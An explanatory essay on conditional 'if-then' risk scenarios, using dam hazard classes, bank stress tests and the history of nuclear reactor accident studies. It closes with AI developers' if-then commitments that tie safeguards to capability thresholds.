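# If-Then Scenarios of Catastrophic Risk: Analysing a Safeguard Failure Without Predicting It

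## What an if-then scenario claims and what it leaves open

An if-then scenario is a way to study a disaster without first settling how likely it is. An analyst assumes that something has gone wrong, often that a safeguard has failed, and works out what would follow. Engineers write such scenarios about dams and reactors, bank supervisors about recessions, climate scientists about emissions, and AI researchers about systems that escape human control. The analyst usually claims less than readers assume, and simple arithmetic shows how much less.

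An engineer studying a flood-control dam above a small town writes, "If the dam breaks this year, there is a 30% chance that the river floods the hospital." The dam is a *safeguard*, meaning any barrier that exists to prevent or limit a harm. The break is the *condition*, or "if" part. The flooded hospital is the *consequence*, or "then" part, which is what would follow according to her analysis. She *stipulates* the condition, meaning that she assumes it for the sake of analysis without claiming that it is true or likely. If she goes on to describe the wave coming down the valley and the roads flooding one by one, she has written a *scenario*, a course of events that follows from stipulated conditions. She still has not made a *forecast*, which is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability.

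American dam regulation depends on separating the consequences of a failure from its likelihood. Regulators give each dam a "hazard potential" class according to what would happen if it failed. *Hazard Potential*, a page from Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, states that the class "does NOT indicate the likelihood of dam failure". The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* counts about 16,745 American dams of high hazard potential as of 2025, which generally means that people would die if one of them failed. A dam in perfect repair can enter this class when a developer builds houses below it, because the class does not measure the dam's condition.

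Climate scientists make the same distinction in their glossaries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, and adds that it is not a forecast. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* notes that a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". This can happen without any change to the model run.

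### From the condition to the overall probability

The engineer's 30% is a *conditional probability*, which is how likely the consequence is if the condition holds. It is usually written P(C|A), where A is the condition and C is the consequence. The mayor, who has to decide whether to move the hospital, presumably wants the *overall probability*, P(C), which is how likely the hospital is to flood this year with everything taken into account.

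Getting from the first number to the second takes two more. One is the chance that the dam breaks, P(A). The other is the chance that the hospital floods even though the dam holds, P(C|not A), since a cloudburst or a blocked culvert could do it too. The law of total probability adds up the two routes:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

Suppose the dam has a 2% chance of breaking this year, and the hospital has a 0.1% chance of flooding if it holds. The chance that the dam breaks and the hospital floods is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The chance that the dam holds and the hospital floods anyway is 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The total chance of a flood at the hospital is therefore 0.00698, or about 0.7%. The engineer's 30% and the mayor's 0.7% don't conflict, because the first is the chance of a flood if the dam breaks and the second is the chance of a flood whether or not it breaks.

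The 2% figure might be unavailable because nobody has inspected the dam for decades, or because two inspectors have and they disagree wildly. P(C) is still a weighted average of 30% and 0.1%, but without the weight we know only that it lies between those two values.

| Chance that the dam breaks, P(A) | Overall chance that the hospital floods, P(C) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 2% | 0.7% |
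| 10% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% |

If P(A) is below about 0.33%, most of the hospital's risk comes from ordinary floods, even if the dam scenario is accurate.

Writers forget P(C|not A) more easily than P(A), because the scenario isn't about it. If P(A) stays at 2% and P(C|A) at 30%, but the chance of a flood with the dam intact is left open, P(C) could be anything from 0.6% to 98.6%. Without P(C|not A), a reader can't tell whether the condition makes the harm more likely. Dam engineers build this comparison into their definitions. In the federal terminology listed on Dam Toolbox, a reference site for the profession, a hazard class covers only *incremental* consequences: the impacts with the failure minus the impacts without it, under the same storm or earthquake. If the storm would have flooded the hospital anyway, that flooding doesn't count toward the dam's hazard class.

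Some forecasters use the formula to check their own intuitions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an expert who puts some event at 10% without much thought. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of the first event with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13% for the first event. The exercise is useful because it shows the expert that the original estimate was inconsistent with the others.

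### A safeguard that fails and a safeguard that someone removes

P(C|A) has a complication of its own: it depends on how A came about.

Suppose 20,000 machines each have a brake. One in ten has a strong motor and the rest have weak ones, but nobody can tell which is which from the outside. The brake fails by itself in 20% of the strong machines and 1% of the weak ones. After its brake fails, a strong machine injures someone in 60% of cases and a weak one in 5%. If someone reports a failed brake, how likely is an injury?

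The 2,000 strong machines account for 400 brake failures and 240 injuries, and the 18,000 weak ones account for 180 brake failures and 9 injuries. That makes 249 injuries from 580 failures, or about 43%.

Next, an inspector picks a machine at random and removes its brake. Its motor is still 10% likely to be strong, because the inspector's choice didn't depend on the motor. The chance of an injury is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

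So the chance of injury without the brake is four times as high when the brake failed by itself as when the inspector removed it. The failed brake is an *observed condition*, one that comes about by itself, and learning of it also gives evidence about its causes. Here it suggests a strong motor, because strong motors make up 10% of the machines but 69% of the failures. The removed brake is an *imposed condition*, one that the analyst or tester brings about, and removing it gives no evidence about why a brake might fail by itself.

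*Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) explains the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this distinction. P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when an outside intervention forces X to the value x, and P(Y|X=x) is the probability of Y when someone merely observes that value. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls a difference between the two *confounding* and gives the usual remedy, which is to hold the common cause fixed. This would work for the machines if the strong ones were painted red, because a red machine without a brake injures someone 60% of the time, whoever or whatever disabled the brake. But the strength of a real system often can't be seen. Selecting the failed brakes from the accident records doesn't help either, because, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out, such passive filtering leaves the common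 causes uncontrolled.

In the extreme case, observing a condition makes an outcome certain, while imposing the condition leaves the outcome's probability unchanged. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the two probabilities differ, using a model in which a common cause U completely determines both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. If X is observed, Y is certain, but if X is forced, Y is only as likely as U was to begin with. A river gauge that breaks in every great storm, and only then, would behave like this. Finding that it had failed by itself would be reason to expect a flood, but smashing it with a hammer would not change the river level.

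The observed figure can also be the lower one. Suppose the brakes failed 20% of the time on the weak machines and 1% of the time on the strong ones. A failed brake would then be evidence of a weak motor, and the chance of injury after an observed failure would drop to about 5%, half the inspector's figure. A tester therefore can't just add a safety margin to the imposed figure. The tester has to know something about why the safeguard fails, which is usually the hard part.

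*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a blog essay about using betting markets to make decisions, gives examples from outside engineering. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Similarly, if people bet on nuclear war conditional on Donald Trump ordering the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, their bets would reflect the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what the order revealed about his mood and what else he might do. Robin Hanson, the economist whose scheme the essay attacks, disputes that this is a flaw. He takes no position on which of the two probabilities a decision needs, but says that the bettors and the decision-maker should use the same one.

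The formula for overall probability uses the observed figure of 43%. Brakes fail in 2.9% of the machines, and 2.9% × 43% gives a 1.2% chance that a given machine loses its brake by itself and hurts someone. Using the inspector's 10.5% by mistake would give 0.3%. His figure is the correct chance of injury if someone removes brakes at random.

The wording of a condition can also shift the number. If the engineer writes "a machine tears its brake loose", most readers will picture a strong machine, and the figure moves towards 60%. The machine's strength is a *built-in mechanism*, a particular cause or capability that the wording implies without stating.

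### When the condition never comes about

The year ends and the dam is still standing. Was the engineer wrong about the hospital?

An engineer who says "if the dam breaks, the hospital floods" isn't wrong just because the dam holds, though philosophers disagree about why. Dorothy Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2025) sets out the rival accounts. On the oldest modern account, which logic textbooks still teach, "if A, C" is false only when A is true and C is false. The engineer's claim is then automatically true if the dam holds, but so is "if the dam breaks, the river will run uphill", which is a serious problem for the account. In Edgington's example, someone is 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that Sue would decline an offer if she got one. On the textbook account, this person should be 91% confident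 that if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it. The same calculation for the dam gives "if it breaks, the hospital floods" a probability of 98.6%, purely because the dam will probably hold.

Edgington prefers an account that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. To judge "if A, C", people add A hypothetically to what they already believe and ask how likely C then looks. Their confidence in the conditional is P(C|A), so possibilities in which A is false don't count. In 1936 Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern probability theory, put the idea in terms of truth values: the conditional is true if A and C both happen, false if A happens without C, and undefined if A doesn't happen. Edgington admits that this also has a drawback, since "If you press that button there will be an explosion" never becomes true if the hearer heeds the warning and doesn't press the button.

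Betting markets already follow de Finetti's rule. A *conditional question* is a forecasting question that is scored only if its condition comes true. If a trader pays 12 cents for a contract on such a question and the condition fails, the trade is cancelled and the trader gets the 12 cents back.

So an uneventful year neither refutes nor supports the engineer's claim, and a scenario writer who counts the lack of refutation as success is cheating. But evidence is often available even when the condition isn't met. Another of Edgington's examples is "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". Nobody has to touch the wire to find out, because the answer depends on whether the wire is live, which a meter can show, and whether the person is insulated. In a third example, a speaker warns someone not to enter a building, the other person stays outside, and the roof falls in. The condition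 was false, but the warning was plainly right. For the dam, the equivalent is to survey the valley, calculate how high the water would rise, and look at what happened below other dams that broke. Even a real break wouldn't settle much by itself, since the engineer expected the hospital to stay dry in 70% of cases.

### Why more detail never makes a story more likely

Scenarios usually include more than one condition and one consequence. A scenario about a dam failure might add that the dam breaks at night, that the phone mast goes down, and that the hospital's backup generator is in the basement. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture, but none can make the whole scenario more probable. This is because every year in which the dam breaks at night and the hospital floods is also a year in which the dam breaks and the hospital floods, but the reverse isn't true.

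It is easy to forget that adding detail makes a scenario less likely overall, because the detail can raise a *conditional* probability and make the scenario more convincing. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of breaking, and a break has a 30% chance of flooding the hospital. The whole scenario then has a probability of 2% × 30% = 0.6%. If we add that the reservoir is full when the dam breaks, the chance of such a break might be only 0.5%, with the hospital flooding in 80% of those cases. The conditional probability of a flood has risen from 30% to 80%, but the probability of the whole scenario has fallen to 0.5% × 80% = 0.4%.

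The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman think people overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is, roughly because they find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the first, higher figure raises their estimate of the second. This fits their experiments, in which people often rated a detailed story as more likely than its outcome alone. Their courtroom example is an attorney who fills in a motive nobody has proved, which makes the case more coherent but less likely to be exactly what happened. They also note that a scenario follows one path of likely steps, whereas many failures can happen in a great many ways that are each unlikely and that no single story covers.

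The detail is still worth including. The most useful detail in the hospital scenario is that the generator is in the basement, because someone can move the generator.

### A claim and a promise can look the same

"If the dam breaks, the hospital will flood" is a claim about the world, and it is wrong if the dam breaks and the hospital stays dry. "If the water reaches the crest, we will sound the sirens" has the same grammar, but it is a promise. It doesn't give the probability that the water will reach the crest. It may also be a prediction about the sirens, but if the water reaches the crest and they stay silent, whoever made the promise has broken it.

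A conditional promise is not broken when its condition never occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who promises to see a doctor if the pain gets worse, and who breaks no promise if it gets better. The textbook reading of "if", on which a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, gives odd results here as well. Suppose a head of department agrees that Fred will give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended, then does everything she can to stop the extension. If she succeeds, she has made the conditional true on that reading, and so has done what she agreed to do. Fred would disagree that she had. Philosophers have not settled the question. Silva (2023), in *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*, argues against the popular view that a conditional promise is a promise made under a supposition.

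A claim needs evidence about floods and valleys, while a promise needs a condition clear enough that the people who made it can't quietly deny it has been met, and some reason to think they will act. The two also get mixed together, because whether people die when the dam breaks depends partly on whether anyone sounds the sirens. An engineer who estimates few deaths may have included an unstated forecast of the dam operator's behaviour in her conditional probability.

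### What the analysis is for

An if-then scenario is useful even if it leaves the overall probability open, partly because many decisions depend on the size of the harm. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Risk Exposure Residual Risk Related to Dams* (2020) notes that a higher hazard class often triggers stricter requirements, such as a larger spillway and more frequent inspections. Owners learn about P(A) through those inspections, so the scenario comes first and helps to decide where learning about P(A) is worth the money.

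An if-then scenario can also test the next barrier. The US central bank's annual stress test assumes a deep recession and checks whether large banks have enough capital to absorb their losses. In the 2026 version (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, and banks with big trading or custody businesses also lose their largest counterparty. The Federal Reserve says the scenarios "are not forecasts". According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the 32 banks lost nearly $708 billion in the test, and their combined ratio of top-quality capital fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, which left them able to go on lending. The results normally matter well before any recession, because the Federal Reserve uses them in part to set how much capital each bank must hold. For the 2026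 test, however, it voted to keep the existing buffer requirements until 2027 so that it could first take in public comments on its models. The test also assumes the recession without specifying its cause. If a real recession were caused by problems in the banks themselves, they might have less capital to absorb losses than the test suggested.

Scenarios also help when people can't agree on P(A) at all. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI policy, makes this argument about AI catastrophe. It cites a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and forecasters with strong track records argued for months over the risk of extinction from AI and barely changed each other's minds. The group proposes checking each policy against several plausible futures instead of waiting for agreement. A policy that works in every future is an easy choice, but most work in some and fail in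 others. The group concedes that somebody then has to judge which futures are more likely.

Even then, the judgement can be rougher than a forecast. Suppose a flood wall for the hospital costs $1 million a year, a flood would do $100 million of damage, and the wall would stop only the water from a broken dam. If a dam break has a 30% chance of flooding the hospital, it costs the hospital $30 million on average, so the wall pays for itself if the dam has more than about a 3.3% chance of breaking in a year. Two inspectors who put that chance at 5% and 40% disagree seriously about the dam, but the wall is worth building on either estimate.

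## Reactor accident studies that assume containment fails

Reactor engineers met these problems early, because people wanted to know what a nuclear disaster would look like before one had happened. In 1957 the US Congress was preparing a law to indemnify the nuclear industry against the cost of accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how large that cost might be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC published Brookhaven's answer as *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957), document number WASH-740. The if-then form is explicit in the subtitle, which refers to "possible consequences if certain assumed accidents, theoretically possible but highly improbable, were to occur".

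### The release that WASH-740 assumed

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called *fission products*, are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so a core without cooling can melt. The last safeguard is the *containment*, a nearly leaktight building around the reactor.

Brookhaven's analysts imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's abstract. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, notes that "large" plants of the time produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and that the imagined site was 30 miles upwind of a major city. The analysts assumed three accidents. In the mildest, the containment held all the fission products, and in the worst, half of them escaped into the air. They also varied the weather, which affects how much a radioactive cloud disperses before it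 reaches the city.

The worst combination gave an estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the US nuclear regulator's historian, the reactor first had to lose its cooling water suddenly, then its emergency cooling and finally its containment had to fail.

The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and, based on their answers, called the probability "exceedingly low", around one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year). At that rate, an accident that killed 3,400 people would cause an average of one death in about 300 reactor-years. But the experts had never seen such an accident, so their estimates were weak evidence, and the AEC acknowledged that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

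The public remembered the study's figure of 3,400 deaths. Time magazine described the study as "full of careful qualifications", reported its figures for deaths, injuries and cost, and remarked that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, which Wellock considers a major mistake. Reactors had grown and held more fission products, so the estimated consequences were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new maximum as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. The AEC hoped that a proper estimate of likelihood would put these figures in context. A contractor working from sparse operating data concluded that a major accident was no more likely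 than one in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million reactor-years to one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000. The regulatory staff judged them useless, and the AEC published nothing until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

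### How event trees replaced the assumed release

By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to try again. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, wrote that a study of consequences without probabilities "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified". Rasmussen and his staff director, Saul Levine, had about 60 people and three years. By the time they finished in October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation from the AEC, so the NRC published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

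The study's main tool was the *event tree*. An event tree starts with one failure and splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Each complete path through the tree is a separate scenario. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that the analysts still describe many of these paths "as if they will surely occur", but then give each one a probability. Conventional safety analysis had required enough backup equipment to guarantee that the safeguards would work at some minimum level, and had then ignored the case in which they all failed.

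In one example, a large pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, and the cooling water drains out. Emergency pumps and tanks should first inject new water and later recirculate the water that has collected below. If either stage fails, the core can melt. Meanwhile, sprays should wash radioactivity out of the air inside the containment, and a heat-removal system should keep the pressure down. The containment itself is the last barrier, but a steam explosion or burning hydrogen might break it, pressure might burst it, its openings might fail to seal, or the molten core might melt through the floor.

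The probabilities multiply, as in this example with invented round numbers. Suppose such a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The core melts by this route once in a million reactor-years. If the containment fails in 5% of those cases, the whole sequence happens once in 20 million reactor-years. The one-in-100 and 5% figures are conditional probabilities, since each assumes that the earlier failures have already happened.

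The multiplication is easy to get wrong because a melted core is evidence of what caused it, and the same cause may also make containment failure more likely. Suppose that containment fails 5% of the time when the power stays on, but that one in ten of the cooling failures comes from a power cut, which also stops the sprays and the heat removal and raises that figure to 90%. The chance of containment failure after a melt is then 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%, nearly three times the 5% figure. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause disables several safeguards at once.

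To estimate the probability of each branch, the analysts used *fault trees*, which trace a failure, such as a dead pump, back to its possible causes, such as a faulty switch, a stuck valve or missing power. Bell Labs had developed the method for the missile program in 1962. Early users in nuclear engineering mostly used it to compare designs because they thought the overall totals were too prone to error, but WASH-1400 set out to calculate the overall total.

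### What happened to the containment after a melt

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) sorted the thousands of accident paths into a few categories of release. An appendix lists each category's estimated probability and the share of the core's iodine that would escape. The third column below gives each category's share of all melts, calculated from those probabilities.

| What happens to the containment (pressurized-water reactor) | Per million reactor-years | Share of core melts | Iodine released |
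|---|---|---|---|
| A steam explosion breaks it open | 0.9 | 1.5% | 70% |
| Pressure bursts it after sprays and heat removal fail | 8 | 13% | 70% |
| Pressure bursts it before the core melts | 4 | 7% | 20% |
| It fails to seal | 1.2 | 2% | 3% to 9% |
| The molten core goes through the floor | 46 | 77% | 0.002% to 0.08% |

The table's rows add up to about 60 melts per million reactor-years, or one every 17,000 reactor-years. In roughly three out of four melts, the core sinks into the ground and the soil traps most of the radioactivity. In the remaining quarter, the containment opens to the air. The one extreme case that WASH-740 had worked out was a small part of the possibilities, at least by Rasmussen's numbers. The worst releases put about 35,000 times as much of the iodine into the air as the mildest.

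The same appendix implies about 29 core melts per million reactor-years for boiling-water reactors, the other American type. That is half as many as for the pressurized type, but the containment fails in 27 of the 29. In one important category, heat removal stops and pressure bursts the containment before the core melts, so asking whether the containment will hold if the core melts gets the order of events wrong.

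The study's estimate of one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years surprised even Rasmussen. That rate was nearly 60 times the traditional one in a million, and with the 100 plants that the study expected by about 1980, it implied a meltdown somewhere in the country every 170 years. Rasmussen had won the AEC commissioners' approval for the full study in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. Wellock says that this earlier estimate was more judgement than method, since little of the fault-tree work existed yet. The completed fault trees also attributed most of the risk to small pipe breaks, human error and common causes, rather than to the large pipe rupture that designers had prepared for.

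### The summary and the 1978 review

Few of the study's readers reached the trees. The executive summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It said that other kinds of accident and natural disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. To keep the figures comparable, those death counts left out cancers that would appear years later.

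Wellock traces this part to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations and added a section comparing nuclear risks with familiar ones. Critics objected that it put well-counted deaths beside highly uncertain estimates. The car figure came from 55,791 real deaths in one year, while the reactor figure came from a model of an event with no examples. About 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melt provided only a weak check on the reactor figure. Even if the true rate had been one melt per 100 reactor-years, there would have been about a 13% chance of no melts in 200.

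The study gave its probabilities of nuclear accidents a margin of error of a factor of five either way. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which reviewed the study for the NRC, mainly criticised that margin. It reported in September 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated how uncertain they were. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an NRC post on the agency's history, says the study's summary presented its very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". The review group still thought the event-tree method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

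In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it kept the trees. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let its coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. Small losses of coolant made worse by human error had accounted for much of the risk in the trees.

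### The 1982 tables and their missing condition

Three Mile Island's containment held, but the NRC still needed to know what would happen if a containment failed so that it could plan where to put reactors. Sandia National Laboratories calculated the consequences of a severe release at each American plant. This release, labelled SST1, assumed that the core had melted and the containment had failed. A House subcommittee made the results public on November 1, 1982, under a title that included the words "Conditional on an 'SST1' Release". According to CCNR, a Canadian anti-nuclear group, the *Washington Post* published them the same day.

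CCNR's reprint lists each plant's peak early deaths, peak early injuries, peak cancer deaths and property damage, but not the chance of the release. For Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, it lists 19,000 early deaths and 156,000 early injuries. Copying introduced at least one error, since CCNR lists 1,190 early deaths for the first unit at Arkansas Nuclear One, while a reprint by NIRS, an American campaign group, lists 1,900.

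The tables were still in use 18 years later. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, opens with the claim that an accident at an American plant could kill more people than the Nagasaki bomb did. The word "conditional" appears only in the footnote, as part of the source's title. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, writes in the next paragraph that consequences alone don't define risk. But newspapers quote first sentences, and his would be true whether the chance of the release were one in a hundred or one in a billion.

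WASH-1400 gives a rough idea of the omitted probability. Its two worst releases from a pressurized-water reactor have a combined probability of about 9 in a million per reactor-year, or one in 110,000. The "peak" toll adds a second condition, because it is the highest toll among the weather conditions the analysts tried.

When the condition is dropped, so is any argument about whether the conditional figure is right. NIRS complained that Sandia's evacuation model ignored bottlenecks on the roads, which would make the tolls too low. Levenson and Rahn (1980), writing for the electricity industry's research institute, had already argued in *Realistic Estimates of the Consequences of Nuclear Accidents* that such tolls were far too high. They pointed out that a swimming pool holds enough water to drown 100,000 people, but nobody measures its danger that way because the water can't get into 100,000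 pairs of lungs. In their view, consequence studies assumed a way for radioactivity to spread that doesn't exist in nature, since iodine and caesium dissolve in water, stick to walls and settle on floors. In this report's terms, their objection was that the studies had a built-in mechanism.

Levenson and Rahn's evidence was good but uneven. Less than one ten-millionth of the core's radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island, but the containment there was intact, so the accident couldn't show what happens when it breaks. A better case was SL-1, a small military reactor in Idaho that blew up in 1961 inside a draughty sheet-metal building, killing three workers. About 20 of its 28,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, but its thermal output was only 3 megawatts. From this sort of record, Levenson and Rahn concluded that a public catastrophe "will not occur". In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor exploded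 and burned for days, spreading fission products across Europe. It was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment, so the accident doesn't show how much an American plant would release, but it did show that a means of dispersal exists.

### A target for the last barrier

Engineers now divide a reactor risk study into three levels, as Lochbaum describes. Level I estimates how often the core suffers damage. Level II assumes core damage and examines how radioactivity could get out, and Level III assumes that it has got out and examines who is harmed. Lochbaum complained that most plant owners had submitted only the first two levels, so the NRC was judging risk without estimates of the consequences. WASH-740, by contrast, described the consequences without establishing how likely they were.

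Once analysts split the work this way, a regulator can set a standard for one level without waiting for agreement about the level before it. American regulators had begun with such a standard but later weakened it. Their 1965 draft of general design rules required the containment to hold even if the emergency cooling failed completely. In 1966 engineers realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might melt through the vessel and breach the containment. The reactor builder General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so dependable that the containment wouldn't need to withstand its failure. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, replied that the company had missed the value of independent lines of defence. The AEC refused to accept better cooling as a full substitute for strong containment, but its 1967 draft asked only for a "substantial margin".

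Later studies turned the old requirement into a quantity that engineers could estimate. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, a 1990 study of five plants also known as NUREG-1150, reports the *conditional containment failure probability*, meaning the chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged. It gives a range of values for early failures and used formal procedures to collect expert judgements where data were lacking. It also went through two drafts, public comment and two peer reviews before publication, apparently a lesson from 1975. Around the same time, the NRC adopted a target that the containment in new reactor designs should fail in no more than about one in ten core-damage accidents.

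A limit on the overall probability of a large release wouldn't have the same effect. If the limit were one release in 100,000 reactor-years, a designer could meet it with core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years and a containment that fails one time in ten. A plant with core damage once in 100,000 reactor-years and a containment that always fails would also meet it, but its safety would depend entirely on an estimate that nobody can check. If core damage were ten times more frequent than estimated, both plants would have ten times the intended releases, but the first plant's containment would still hold in nine accidents out of ten, while the second plant would have nothing to stop a release once cooling failed. This is the reason to assume that the earlier safeguards have failed, even when their designers are sure that they won't.

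The WASH-1400 plants did badly by this standard, with a conditional probability of containment failure of about 23% for the pressurized type and 93% for the boiling-water type. The 23% figure leaves out cores that melt through the floor, and it rises to 100% if those count as containment failures. So a target of this kind needs to define failure by how much radioactive material must escape, and how soon.

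A real safety improvement can also make a plant score worse on the target. Suppose an engineer found a way to prevent half of the mildest melts in WASH-1400's pressurized-water reactor, which account for 40 of the 60 melts per million reactor-years. The plant would be safer, with 20 fewer melts over that period. But the containment would now open in 14 of 40 melts instead of 14 of 60, so the conditional failure probability would rise from 23% to 35%. The containment would be as strong as before, and only the mix of accidents would have changed. A regulator therefore can't rank plants on the conditional probability alone and has to consider the core-damage frequency too.

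### Whether probabilities prevent misreading

AEC officials commissioned WASH-1400 largely because they believed that estimating probabilities would stop people from misreading WASH-740. One official thought the new study would "bury" the older one. Climate scientists later had a similar argument about whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios.

Publishing probabilities did not stop the public from misreading accident studies. WASH-1400, the Rasmussen report, gave a probability for every release. In its *Introductory Note* to the report, the campaign group CCNR still presented the worst case, 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness, as the "bottom line". Readers had singled out the largest number in 1957 too, and that number was nearly the same as CCNR's.

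The probabilities also misled people on the other side. Devanney's blog post *lies damned lies and probabilistic* quotes Herbert Kouts, the AEC's head of reactor safety research, telling the Associated Press in January 1974 that preliminary results suggested "there will never be a major accident in a nuclear power plant". Kouts put the odds of a major catastrophe at between one in a billion and one in ten billion per reactor per year. WASH-740 could not have supported the word "never", because it described the probability of such an accident as unknown.

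In a dispute over how often a reactor might fail to shut down when it should, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff assumed that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense", and by 1975 he was writing that probabilistic numbers could be made to prove anything. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, thinks that little has changed. He compared the NRC's and the industry's calculations for ten serious events from 1969 to 1979 and found that the industry's figures averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. For ten serious violations since 2000, the average was 12.7%.

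But his comparison understates the progress. The older average includes Three Mile Island, where the industry and the NRC both put the risk of a meltdown at 100% because it had already happened. Excluding that event, the industry's figures for the other nine average about 2% of the NRC's. The gap has therefore shrunk from around fiftyfold to around eightfold, which is a real improvement but still too wide to justify quoting a single number.

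Defenders of probabilities have a better argument than public relations, which is that working out an estimate can expose experts' mistakes. Before WASH-1400, nuclear experts had believed for two decades that meltdowns were one-in-a-million events, because nobody had to show how that figure was derived. To build the study's event and fault trees, analysts had to write down each step, and doing so discredited the belief. The useful part of the result also didn't depend much on the disputed estimate of total meltdown risk. An engineer who learns that small pipe breaks contribute more risk than large ones can retrain the operators and improve the valves, whether the core melts once in 17,000 reactor-years or once in 3,000.

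## AI rules and tests that assume a capability or a missing safeguard

Reactor engineers can agree on a limit for containment failure even if they disagree about how often cores melt. Some AI companies have adopted similarly conditional rules, usually called *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the mitigations aren't ready.

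### A promise that needs no date

Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the *tripwire* if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user. The developer must also make terrorists highly unlikely to be able to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

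The 10% is a conditional probability, the chance that such a person would succeed if they tried with the model's help. The commitment includes no estimate of how many people would try, or of whether any model will ever be that capable. Because it is a promise and not a claim, it doesn't require a forecast of when X will arrive. Someone who expects the capability next year, and so expects to need strong protections soon, can support the same commitment as someone who thinks it will never arrive and expects to pay for little more than some testing.

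A company can promise to have a safeguard in place before a capability arrives without forecasting when that will be, but it will struggle to keep the promise without a forecast. Suppose that good enough security takes three years to build and the capability arrives after one. To keep its promise, the company would have to accept a two-year delay, just when the model has become most valuable. Karnofsky therefore suggests that companies use their own predictions about capabilities to plan their work on safeguards.

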